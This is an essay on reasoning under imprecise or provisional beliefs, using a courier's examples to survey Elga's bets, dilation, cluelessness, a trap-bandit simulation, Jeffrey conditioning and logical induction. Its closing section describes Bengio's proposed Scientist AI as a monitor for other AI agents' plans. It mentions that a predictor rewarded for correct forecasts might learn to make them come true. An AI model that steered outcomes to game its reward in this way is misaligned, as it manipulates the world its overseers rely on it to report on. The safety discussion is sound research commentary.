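Suppose someone offers the courier two bets, one after the other, on whether the bridge will be open tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if the bridge is open and wins $15 if it is closed. Bet B wins $15 if the bridge is open and loses $10 if it is closed. The courier has to decide on Bet A before being offered Bet B, but knows in advance that both offers are coming and learns nothing about the bridge in between. Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not the bridge is open.

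Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses bets like these to argue that a perfectly rational agent always has precise credences. If the courier's credence that the bridge will be open is *p*, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. These values add up to $5, so at least one is positive, and a courier with a precise credence will take at least one bet. If the courier instead has a credal set that runs from 0.1 to 0.8, Bet A could be worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Many rules for choosing with a credal set then allow the courier to refuse both bets, although taking both would leave them $5 better off whether or not the bridge is open. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this, but admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

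Defenders of credal sets could look for a rule that prevents the double refusal, such as betting according to the midpoint of the range, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if the bridge is open would then be worth exactly $45 to the courier, but someone who thinks the evidence is too vague for a precise credence should also think it too vague for a precise price. Defenders could instead say that refusing Bet A narrows the courier's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so Bet B looks attractive. Elga objects that opinions shouldn't change without new evidence. By the same rule, someone with no clear view about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket.

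It seems more natural for the courier to plan to accept Bet B when refusing Bet A, and then stick to that plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has no clear view about rain. Bet B offers her the same gains and losses whether or not she has already refused Bet A, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept it in one case and not in the other. He says a bare rule against breaking plans would be about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. The comparison is unfair, because keeping the plan serves Sally's interest in money. It stops her from making a set of choices that is sure to leave her with less than she could have had.

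Some cautious agents don't need a special rule about plans because they can just look ahead. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded this for an agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value. The agent foresees that if it accepts Bet A, it will also accept Bet B, since the second bet turns a risky position into a certain gain of $5, and that if it refuses Bet A, it will refuse Bet B too and gain nothing. So it accepts both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that the value of the first bet depends on whether the agent will accept the second. He proves that at least one well-known rule for credal sets meets a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement, though the most permissive rules fail even that. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that an agent with imprecise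 credences can make reasonable sequences of choices, and that Elga assumes too much about what rationality demands.

Looking ahead works only if the agent knows which bets are coming. If Bet B comes as a surprise, a courier who goes by the lowest expected value refuses Bet A and then Bet B, whereas a courier with a precise credence takes at least one. However, taking one bet doesn't guarantee a profit. A courier with a credence of 0.8 that the bridge will be open takes only Bet B, and loses $10 if the bridge is closed. Elga's bets show that an agent with a credal set can miss a guaranteed gain, but not that it will end up with less money than an agent whose precise credence is wrong.

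### Paying not to learn

An agent that foresees its own later choices may prefer to learn nothing before making them. The cause is dilation, in which new evidence makes a precise credence imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains dilation with Roger White's 2010 example. Suppose you have no idea whether a certain claim is true. A friend who knows writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the coin's own markings, so you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it.

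Before the toss, your credence in heads is one half. Suppose the coin lands with the claim showing. Then it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads must now equal your credence in the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the denial is showing. So you know before the toss that you will lose a well-founded credence, whichever side you see.

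White thought this absurd, since seeing a claim you know nothing about seems irrelevant to how the coin landed. But it is relevant to anyone with a view about the claim, because someone who is 90% confident of it should now be 90% confident of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a group of people with different views about the claim, who all agree about the coin before the toss and disagree afterwards. None of them has reasoned badly, and a credal set behaves like the group. This comparison makes dilation much less mysterious, but dilation can still leave the agent worse off.

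In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that has precise credences and maximizes expected value can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Looking lets the agent pick the best action for the case it finds itself in, instead of one action for every case.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows how dilation can make this result fail. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the marbles are divided, the chance of black is one half, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. An agent that judges bets by their lowest expected value takes it.

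Now suppose the agent first learns which urn the marble came from. That urn might hold only black marbles, only white ones or any mixture, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. The agent refuses it and gets nothing. Since the agent can foresee this, it will pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it was. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had already shown in 2008 that agents with credal sets may pay to avoid free evidence.

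Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent whose uncertainty is represented by a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, and that doing so avoids dilation. But if this agent heard the news and ignored it, it would have to make the bet even though its own rule now requires it to refuse.

The infra-Bayesian update deals with the problem by having the agent still count what it would have received in the cases it has ruled out. Let *q* be the chance of black in the urn it hears about. The bet is worth 4*q* − 1 with that urn and 3 − 4*q* with the other, so betting in both cases is worth 1 on average, whatever *q* is. Refusing with the urn it hears about and betting with the other could be worth as little as −0.5. The agent therefore bets, and it has no reason to pay to avoid hearing about the urn.

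Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an action only if some other action is better under every distribution in the set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits the agent to do so. Based on earlier results, they think no rule for credal sets can do better. Permitting this waste of money is a weak recommendation for a rule, but it is better than requiring it.

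### Plans the agent abandons

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that nearly anyone who makes the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn faces similar trouble, because someone who has bet on "black or yellow" may want to switch to "red or yellow" after hearing that the ball drawn is not yellow.

Suppose the courier can either take the bet on "red or yellow" for free or pay $1 for a more flexible bet. With the flexible bet, someone tells them whether the ball is yellow. If it is, they win $100, and if it isn't, they choose between red and black. A courier who doesn't foresee that they will change their mind pays the dollar, intending to choose black. When the ball turns out not to be yellow, they choose red instead. Their choices amount to the bet on "red or yellow", so whatever color the ball is, they end up $1 poorer than if they had taken the free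 bet.

A courier who foresees the change of mind will try to prevent it. Hearing the news would leave them with "red or yellow", whose lowest expected value is $33.33 below that of "black or yellow", so they would pay up to $33.33 not to hear it.

The courier could also carry out the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the courier's later choices will then depend on costs that no longer matter. Suppose yellow pays nothing, but the courier can pay a fee in advance to make it win too. If the fee is $30, the courier pays it and, if the ball turns out not to be yellow, bets on black. If the fee is $40, the courier declines and, if the ball turns out not to be yellow, bets on red. By then the courier knows the ball isn't yellow and can't recover any fee paid, so neither the fee nor the payoff on yellow should affect the choice between red and black. Economics teachers try hard to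 stop students from reasoning this way about money they have already spent.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that people who see these consequences should be embarrassed by their choices and revise them. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the consequences come from an unavoidable trade-off. Savage's agents ignore outcomes that can no longer happen and carry out the plans that looked best at the start. An agent that makes the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn can't always do both. Siniscalchi agrees that walking into the certain loss of a dollar is indefensible, but he sees nothing irrational in giving up either of these two properties, as long as the agent does so consistently.

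Siniscalchi also denies that a courier who refuses the news dislikes information. If the courier could commit to black in advance, they would have no reason to refuse it. But the news comes with a chance to change their mind, which they want to avoid, much as a smoker who is trying to quit flushes away the cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this comparison and answered that a smoker is stuck with the craving, while the courier is free to change how they think about uncertainty. Siniscalchi replies that we should consider only the preferences people still have after reflection, and that such a preference is as real as a craving.

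This shows that the courier can be consistent, but the courier still has to solve a problem that someone with precise credences doesn't have. Hill (2020) thinks the problem arises because economists have misstated the requirement to follow through on plans, and that a better version doesn't conflict with aversion to unknown odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism is also limited, since they explicitly leave aside agents like Bewley's, whose preferences are incomplete, and agents that minimize regret.

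### When no action is better under every model

Bewley's agents have no preference when their models conflict, and if the set of models is wide enough, the models conflict over almost every choice. Philosophers who study how to do the most good have independently run into this problem, which resembles Colotes's question about the door and the wall.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves considers someone who wants to improve the world over its whole future. Helping a stranger across the road could change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. Greaves thinks we can set such effects aside, because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. The long-run effects of a malaria charity are harder to set aside. Saving children's lives may change the size of later populations, and nobody knows how to weigh the serious arguments that this would be good in the long run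 against those that it would be bad. A precise credence seems arbitrary here, and a credal set seems a natural alternative.

In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen combined such a set with the permissive rule that Bradley and Steele prefer. He argued that a donor who cares equally about everyone, including future people, may then be unable to say that the malaria charity is better than one that grants wishes to sick children. Since 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni has argued in a series of essays that the problem is more fundamental, because nobody has thought of many of the important consequences and people understand others only vaguely. He thinks this unawareness leaves an impartial altruist with no justification for preferring any action to another.

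Vasco Grilo rejects this conclusion in a 2026 forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, because the argument relies on imprecise credences and Grilo agrees with Elga that credences should be precise. But Elga leaves open whether the same evidence could permit several precise credences. Two donors with the same evidence might therefore have different credences and favor different charities. Each would know what to do, but neither would have a better forecast than the donor who admitted to being clueless.

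More evidence may not help someone who starts with no opinion. Suppose the courier finds a street where the map shows it, and this is nine times as likely if the map is accurate as if it isn't. If the courier's credences in the map ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, they now range from 0.5 to about 0.99. But if they ranged from 0 to 1, they still do, because a low enough starting credence remains low after any amount of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley accepted it as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that a slightly narrower range can still lead to reasonable conclusions. An agent that wants to learn therefore has to rule out some starting credences before it sees any evidence.

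The severity of the paralysis depends on what the agent is trying to do. A courier who wants to deliver a parcel by five o'clock doesn't need to know how the delivery will affect the population in 2300. Even the donor can still act, because the permissive rule allows every option. They can give out of habit or affection, but they can no longer say that they chose the better charity.

### The trap bandit

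Imaginary bets can show that an agent loses something by suspending judgment, but not how much it loses in a given environment. Aryal and colleagues measured this loss for their infra-Bayesian agent in a simulation called the trap bandit. An agent chooses repeatedly between two levers. One has a 70% chance of giving one point and the other has a 30% chance, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the lever that gives points more often is also a trap, which occasionally takes 1,000 points from the agent.

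The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary credences about which lever gave a reward more often, but none about whether the world was safe or risky, so it guarded against the worse case. The Bayesian agents used for comparison started with a specific credence that the world was risky. The table shows results for two settings, one where 99% of worlds were risky and one where 1% were. Regret is how many fewer points an agent could expect than one that knew which world it was in.

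| Setting | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Bayesian, correct prior (99% risky) | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Bayesian, wrong prior (1% risky) | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| Mostly safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| Mostly safe | Bayesian, correct prior (1% risky) | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

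The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior assumed the world was safe and kept pulling the trapped lever. Another version explored more by drawing one of its hypotheses at random each time and acting on it, but its catastrophe rate was almost as high, at 64.5%.

The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped lever. On those assumptions, the cautious agent pulled the trapped lever once in a typical risky run, while the agent with the wrong prior pulled it about 64 times. In a typical safe run, the cautious agent pulled the worse lever 99 times. It could expect to collect about 30 points when 70 were available, and it avoided the only lever from which it could have learned that the world was safe.

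We can also calculate when this caution is worthwhile. If *a* is the chance that the world is risky, pulling the lever that gives a reward more often is worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 × *a*, or 0.7 − 10*a*. The other lever is worth 0.3. Leaving aside what the agent might learn, the first lever is therefore better only if *a* is below 4%. An agent with good evidence that *a* is this low does worse by ignoring that evidence, but an agent with no idea whether *a* is 1% or 99% has a good reason to avoid the trap.

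But an agent doesn't need a credal set to avoid the trapped lever. A Bayesian agent that began with a credence of one half in a risky world would value the lever at 0.7 − 5 = −4.3 and avoid it too. The experiment didn't include such an agent. Its Bayesian agent had a prior that was almost as wrong as possible, and the infra-Bayesian agent had no advantage over one with a correct prior. So the result is strong evidence that a confident mistake can be disastrous, but much weaker evidence that an agent should do without credences.

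The problem was also very simple. The agents had two levers and a short list of possible worlds that always included the true one. The experiment therefore didn't test how the agents would cope if the true world were missing from their list, and handling that case is the main reason for developing infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues say their methods don't yet extend to large sets of hypotheses or to problems in which one decision affects the next.

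Another test used levers whose chances of paying out could change before every pull. The first lever's chance was always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4 per pull. At worst, when the first lever's chance was 0.7 and the second's was 0.4, it averaged 0.3 less per pull than it would have with the first. A Bayesian agent whose prior favored the first lever could average up to 0.5 less per pull than it would have with the second. However, a Bayesian agent that gave equal weight to all the possibilities would also have chosen the second lever.

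The infra-Bayesian agent would have stayed with the second lever even if the first had paid more often for a long time. That makes sense if an opponent controls the levers and may be setting a trap, but it wastes the evidence if the chances are stable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn in a similar way. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged them in their own favor, so people learn to be wary of such bets. They apply that habit to an experimenter's urn, where nobody can change the odds after seeing their choice.

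### Equal shares against fitted models

Investors face a comparable decision. Under the standard theory, they should estimate each asset's average return, how much it varies and how it moves with the other assets' returns, then calculate the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. An investor who doesn't trust any such estimates can divide the money equally among the assets, which requires no view about which will do best.

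Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the two approaches in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). They fitted fourteen models to past returns in seven datasets and checked how the resulting portfolios did afterwards. No model consistently beat equal shares. The best portfolio in theory does at least as well as an equal split, but errors in the estimates outweighed that advantage. The researchers calculated, using figures typical of the American stock market, that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

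Later studies were more favorable to the models. In *In Defense of Optimization* (2010), Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington attributed the poor results to estimating average returns from only five or ten years of data. With simple long-run assumptions about returns instead, the calculated portfolios usually beat equal shares. In *It's All in the Timing* (2012), Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek also found that the earlier comparison had put the models at a disadvantage. They beat equal shares with strategies that relied mainly on how much each asset's returns varied, which is much easier to estimate than the average return.

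These findings support suspending judgment about some parts of a model and not others. An investor loses little by having no opinion about which stock will grow fastest, because a few years of returns provide very little evidence about growth. The investor loses more by having no opinion about which stock is more volatile, since volatility can be estimated much better from the same returns. Similarly, after fifty trips over the bridge, the courier should use their own record to estimate how long the crossing takes, but fifty safe trips are much weaker evidence about a collapse that might happen once in a thousand crossings. If a collapse would be fatal and the ring road adds only a few minutes, the courier can take the ring road without settling on a probability.

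## Can an agent's beliefs stay provisional for ever?

A courier can suspend judgment about a map until better evidence turns up. It is harder to see how an agent could hold all its beliefs provisionally for ever. If every belief is open to revision, so is the belief that every belief is open to revision. Agents also rely on evidence, plans and a list of possibilities, and it is not obvious that all of these can be open to revision too.

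### Whether the doubt applies to itself

Greek philosophers noticed this problem before there were any skeptical schools. Metrodorus of Chios, a student of Democritus, wrote that "none of us knows anything, not even this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he was guarding against the objection that someone who flatly denies there is any knowledge seems to claim to know that. He added that people do not know what knowing is, to answer the further objection that anyone who uses the word seems to understand at least that much.

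The Pyrrhonists said "I determine nothing" and, according to Diogenes Laertius, did not determine even that. Sextus explained that such phrases only report how things strike the speaker at the time. He compared them to purgative drugs, which drive themselves out of the body along with the humors.

An argument for skepticism might leave someone undecided about everything, including the argument itself, much as a drug can cure a patient and then leave the body. This comparison explains how the argument could cause someone to suspend judgment, but it doesn't give them a reason to do so. If a critic asks for a reason, a consistent skeptic can't answer that the argument is sound. The skeptic can only point out that the critic's own standards of reasoning lead to the argument's conclusion. That is awkward for a critic who wants to keep those standards, but it gives nobody else a reason to become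 a skeptic.

*No more this than that* (Alican, 2017) defends the Pyrrhonists against the related charge that they must judge opposing arguments to be equally strong before they can suspend judgment. Like Sextus, Alican treats this equality as an impression the skeptic has about one question at a time, not a conclusion about arguments in general. But Alican also sees why critics are suspicious. If every inquiry ends in a tie, the skeptic will presumably come to expect ties, and Sextus mentions eminent Pyrrhonists who made suspending judgment their goal. A skeptic could perhaps expect a tie as people expect fire when they see smoke, without believing that the next inquiry must end in one.

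The claim that every belief is open to revision is less at risk of refuting itself than the claim that every claim is false, which would be false if it were true. A belief can be both true and open to revision. The courier can hold that any of their beliefs might change, including this one, which might change if they ever find a belief that nothing could overturn.

A courier who calls their beliefs provisional might mean that none of their credences ever reaches certainty, that they could take back what they now count as evidence, or that they could revise the whole list of possibilities they consider. One of these can be true of an agent without the others.

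### Keeping credences below certainty

In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) proposed that when a quantity has finitely many possible values, nobody should give any of them a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. The laws of probability allow a credence of zero, but an agent that follows Bayes's rule can never raise it, just as it can never lower a credence of 1.

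A credence can get very close to 1 and still fall. Suppose the courier starts with a credence of one half that the map is accurate. An accurate map shows 99% of its streets in the right place, and an inaccurate one shows only 11% correctly. Each street the courier finds where the map shows it therefore multiplies the odds that the map is accurate by 9. After five such streets, the odds are 9⁵ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, and the courier's credence is 0.99998.

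The next three streets are missing. A missing street is 89 times as likely if the map is inaccurate (0.89 against 0.01), so each one divides the odds that the map is accurate by 89. The courier's credence falls to 0.998, then 0.88, then 0.08. A courier who started with a credence of 1 would still be certain of the map.

Lindley also gives a social reason for the rule. Two scientists who disagree can design an experiment to settle the matter, but the experiment is useless if one of them is certain the other is wrong. He makes an exception for logic, because a long and accurate calculation can establish the millionth digit of π.

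### Taking back evidence

An agent that uses Bayes's rule becomes certain of whatever it learns. When the courier finds a street where it should be, the rule permanently raises their credence that it is there to 1, even though they may have misread the street sign.

Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for uncertain evidence. Let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be the possibilities that an observation bears on directly, exactly one of which is true. The agent's new credence in any claim *A* is

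*P*′(*A*) = Σ *P*(*A*|*E*ᵢ)*P*′(*E*ᵢ).

*P*(*A*|*E*ᵢ) is the agent's credence in *A* given *E*ᵢ, which stays the same, and *P*′(*E*ᵢ) is its new credence in *E*ᵢ. Suppose there is a notice at the far end of the bridge. The courier has a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is closed if the notice is red, and 0.2 if it isn't. A glance at dusk gives the courier a credence of 0.8 that the notice is red, so their new credence that the bridge is closed is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The courier then shines a flashlight on the notice, and their credence that it is red drops to 0.1. Their credence that the bridge is closed falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27.

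This works only if the glance doesn't change the figures of 0.9 and 0.2, a condition called rigidity. If the courier also sees cars crossing, those figures should change. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains that Jeffrey did not think the condition always holds. He also denied that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world, and he called his general view radical probabilism.

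One could object that the courier's 80% confidence must rest on an observation they are certain of. In the essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents, imagines Jeffrey's answer. The courier is not certain of having seen a notice, and knows nothing about the light that reached their eyes or the signals in their optic nerves. They may be certain of having had some experience, but that doesn't explain why they are 80% confident of red. This argument is persuasive about people, but a machine's designers could more easily have it treat its camera data as certain and reason about whether the camera works.

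Jeffrey's rule has a defect of its own, because the final credences can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the courier has a credence of 0.3 that the bridge and the ferry are both running, 0.3 that neither is, and 0.2 for each of the other two cases. A faint bell raises the credence in the ferry to 0.6, and a glimpse of the bridge then raises the credence in the bridge to 0.6. Because the bridge and the ferry tend to run together, the glimpse also raises the credence in the ferry, to about 0.615. If the glimpse comes first, the two final credences are swapped. Jeffrey came to prefer specifying how strongly each observation counts, rather than the credence it should produce. If the bell multiplies the odds for the ferry by 1.5 and the glimpse does the same for the bridge, both credences end up at about 0.62 in either order.

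Jeffrey also allowed people to change their credences without following any formula, but *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) shows that there are still limits. Suppose the courier is 50% confident that the bridge will be open on Sunday, but knows that tomorrow they will be either 60% or 80% confident. Today they will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge is open on Sunday. Tomorrow they will pay at least 60 cents to buy it back, so they are sure to lose money. To avoid such losses, today's credence must equal the average of tomorrow's possible credences, weighted by how likely each one is. If 60% and 80% are equally likely, the courier should be 70% confident now.

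The condition assumes that someone will eventually find out the truth and settle the bets. Skyrms jokingly sets this for Judgment Day. The condition also needs a restriction, because someone who expects to take a drug that will make them certain the bridge is open should not become more confident now. Demski says that agents have reason to trust what they will conclude by thinking well, but not whatever they happen to believe next.

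An agent that meets the condition can go on revising its credences for ever, but it must expect them to settle. Suppose the courier's credence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. Someone could buy a ticket from them at 40 cents, sell it back at 60, and repeat this for ever. But the credence may settle at 0.5, so an agent's opinion can become stable without favouring either answer.

### When the truth is not on the list

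Neither Cromwell's rule nor Jeffrey's covers possibilities an agent has never considered. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if an agent keeps using Bayes's rule when none of its hypotheses is true, its credence concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, even if none of them is very close.

Suppose the bridge is open on 70% of days, but the courier considers only two possibilities, 40% and 90%, and initially thinks they are equally likely. If the bridge is open on 70 of the first 100 days, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of 90%. If it is open on 700 of the first 1,000 days, the odds are more than ten trillion to 1. The courier becomes almost certain of something false without ever giving either hypothesis a credence of 0 or 1.

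When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose the bridge has a one-half chance of being open each day, independently of other days, but the courier's two hypotheses put that chance at one third and two thirds. Each open day doubles the odds on the two-thirds hypothesis and each closed day halves them. The numbers of open and closed days will be equal again and again. Each time, the courier's credence in either hypothesis returns to one half, then moves to one third or two thirds the next day. The courier still meets Skyrms's condition, because they are certain that one of the hypotheses is true and so expect their credence to settle.

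Adding hypotheses helps an agent until it meets a pattern that none of them covers. Lindley imagines a scientist who is certain that a series of ones and zeros works like tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros, the scientist still thinks a one is as likely as a zero. A scientist who allows for a biased coin will learn from the zeros, but will miss the pattern if ones and zeros alternate. A model in which each digit depends on the one before can capture that pattern, but it fails on a series that repeats 011. Lindley therefore advises people to work with a simple model while reserving some credence for richer ones, and to switch when the data look too surprising.

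It is less clear what to do when the data look surprising and no better model comes to mind. Lindley compares a series with ones in every odd place to a series with ones only in the prime-numbered places. The two are equally improbable if the digits are like coin tosses. He thinks the alternating series should make a scientist look for another model, but that the prime series is just an unusual observation, because no reasonable alternative would explain it. Demski thinks people are often right to lose confidence in a hypothesis without a replacement. They move some credence to "not the hypotheses I know", even though this category has not predicted the data any better, because similar signs of trouble have been reliable in the past.

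Demski's advice seems better for someone who has to act. If the courier keeps finding streets that no edition of the map shows, he or she should allow more time and check more often, even with no idea what the right map looks like. Lindley's point is still a useful warning, because anyone who looks hard enough will find something unusual in any long series.

### Certainty about one's own success

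Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that Bayesian agents can't admit that their methods might fail in the long run ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose the courier records every day whether the bridge is open, and wants to know whether it will ever close for good. No finite record can settle this, since a bridge that has been closed for a year may reopen. Belot calls an agent open-minded about such a question if, whatever the record so far, some further evidence could raise its credence to at least one half and other evidence could lower it below one half.

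Someone who controls the bridge can keep such a courier guessing for ever. They close it until the courier thinks it is probably closed for good, then open and close it until the courier thinks it probably isn't, and repeat. Belot proves that there are very many records like this, in the sense that if two players took turns deciding what happens to the bridge over the next stretch of days, the second could always keep the courier from settling, whatever the first did. Yet a Bayesian courier has to give the set of all such records a probability of zero. Belot accepts that every other method would also fail on many records, but users of other methods are free to admit this.

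A Bayesian could answer that neither the weather nor the highway department is trying to outwit anyone, so records that an opponent could easily produce may still be very unlikely. But some forecasters do face opponents. Belot describes a place where it snows exactly when the forecaster gives snow a probability below one half. No Bayesian forecaster can do well there, yet each is certain in advance that their forecasts will match how often it snows.

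Belot's argument relies on countable additivity, the principle that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. *Bayesian Humility* (Elga, 2016) argues that Bayesians who do not accept this principle can doubt that they will reach the truth. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando) keeps the principle and finds several natural kinds of question on which success is typical in Belot's sense too. But sufficiently complex kinds always include some questions on which failure is typical. An agent that keeps the principle can therefore doubt every hypothesis on its list while being certain that its way of learning will work.

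### New possibilities and longer thought

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for agents that discover a new possibility. The agent reduces its credence in each old possibility by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the courier has a credence of 0.6 that the bridge is open, 0.3 that it is closed for repairs and 0.1 that it is closed by a flood. The courier then realizes that the bridge might be open only to pedestrians, and gives this a credence of 0.2. The old credences shrink to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. If the courier later rules out the new possibility, Bayes's rule restores the original figures.

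The rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get. It also leaves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged, and the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that a discovery should sometimes change them. Suppose the courier learns that drawbridges exist and that this bridge might be one. The new possibility is that the bridge is up to let a ship through. But drawbridges also have machinery that breaks down, so closure for repairs is now more likely relative to the bridge being open to traffic. Defenders of the rule can treat this as a discovery followed by ordinary learning, although the courier may not be able to separate the two.

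An agent can also change its mind just by thinking for longer. A courier with 20 parcels can deliver them in about 2.4 billion billion orders. The courier may be fairly confident of having found the shortest route, then work out a shorter one without learning anything new about the streets. This should never happen under the standard theory, in which a coherent agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

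Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory of such changes, called logical induction, in 2016. Their algorithm gives probabilities to mathematical claims, such as that the millionth digit of π is 7, and revises them as it calculates. It treats the probabilities as prices in an imaginary market and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

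Demski treats logical induction as one way of working out Jeffrey's ideas in detail. Its main advantage is that the agent does not need the true hypothesis on its list. Suppose events the agent considers 80% likely keep happening 90% of the time. A trader could keep buying tickets for 80 cents that are worth 90 cents on average. The agent must therefore eventually correct its prices, even if it has no theory of why they were wrong, whereas Bayes's rule does not guarantee such a correction.

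Logical induction's guarantees apply only in the long run, however, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also never revises the way it sets prices. Logical induction therefore shows that an agent can recover from wrong hypotheses, but not that it can revise its whole way of learning.

### Doubts about doubts

A courier who is 90% confident that a bridge is open can ask how confident they should be in that figure, and then how confident they should be in their answer. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that every such check adds a new doubt, and that people who kept checking would end up with no confidence.

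But a courier who checks and discovers that they are usually too cautious should become more confident. If the courier thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 95% or 85%, the average is still 90%, and only the average matters for a choice they have to make now.

The further doubts do affect whether the courier should find out more. An estimate of 90% based on a thousand recorded crossings will hardly change after one more, but one based on a stranger's remark might change a lot. The courier should keep checking only while the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort. They could question that calculation too, but they don't have to, and in practice people stop when further thought no longer seems worthwhile. This is harder for agents that use credal sets, because they have no average to rely on.

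### Plans that need something fixed

Plans appear to require more certainty than an agent has if its beliefs always stay provisional. The courier can't rethink the route at every corner after telling a customer to wait at the bridge at five o'clock. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions are useful partly because people resist reconsidering them. Someone who has settled on a plan can work out the details, rule out whatever conflicts with it, and let other people rely on it. People need settled plans because they have little time to think and have to coordinate with others.

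A plan can be stable without being irrevocable. Suppose a courier could rethink the route at each of 30 junctions, taking a minute each time, and that doing so would save 10 minutes on one trip in twenty. The rethinking would take half an hour per trip and save half a minute on average. The courier does better to keep to the plan unless something specific happens, such as finding a barrier across the road. According to Bratman, whether it is reasonable to stick to a plan depends largely on whether the agent's habits of reconsidering serve it well over time. The courier therefore has to settle what to do, but their beliefs about the city can stay provisional.

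Lindley's advice to work with a simple model applies a similar idea to beliefs. He shows that if a model has a probability of 99%, treating it as certain changes no other probability by more than 0.02. An error that small is harmless when the courier is choosing between two safe roads. It could be fatal if the model gives a deadly accident a probability of one in 10,000, because the true figure could be a hundred times higher. So an agent can treat a model as settled for one decision and not for another, much as Bratman took the condition of his chair for granted but not that of his ladder.

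### An AI that keeps many theories in play

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system built to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. The system would keep many theories under consideration and give its answers as probabilities.

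One proposed use of Scientist AI is to check the plans of other AI systems. Suppose an AI agent plans to send a truck across a frozen river, and Scientist AI has three theories about the ice, with credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Under these theories, the probability of an accident is 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5 respectively. A system that used only the most probable theory would report a risk of 0.1%. Averaging over all three, weighted by credence, gives a risk of about 5%, nearly all of it from the least probable theory. If the people in charge block anything riskier than 1%, the truck won't be allowed to cross.

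Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent the system from developing aims of its own. A system rewarded whenever its predictions come true might learn to make them come true. They therefore suggest a training objective that does not depend on the real-world effects of the system's answers. They also suggest limiting the system to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design.

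Because Scientist AI only answers questions, it can remain undecided between theories indefinitely, but someone else has to choose the 1% limit and decide what to do with the truck. Averaging protects people only against dangers that at least one of the theories predicts. If all three theories left out the current that thins the ice near the bank, the reported risk could be far too low.

### An AI that lets people decide

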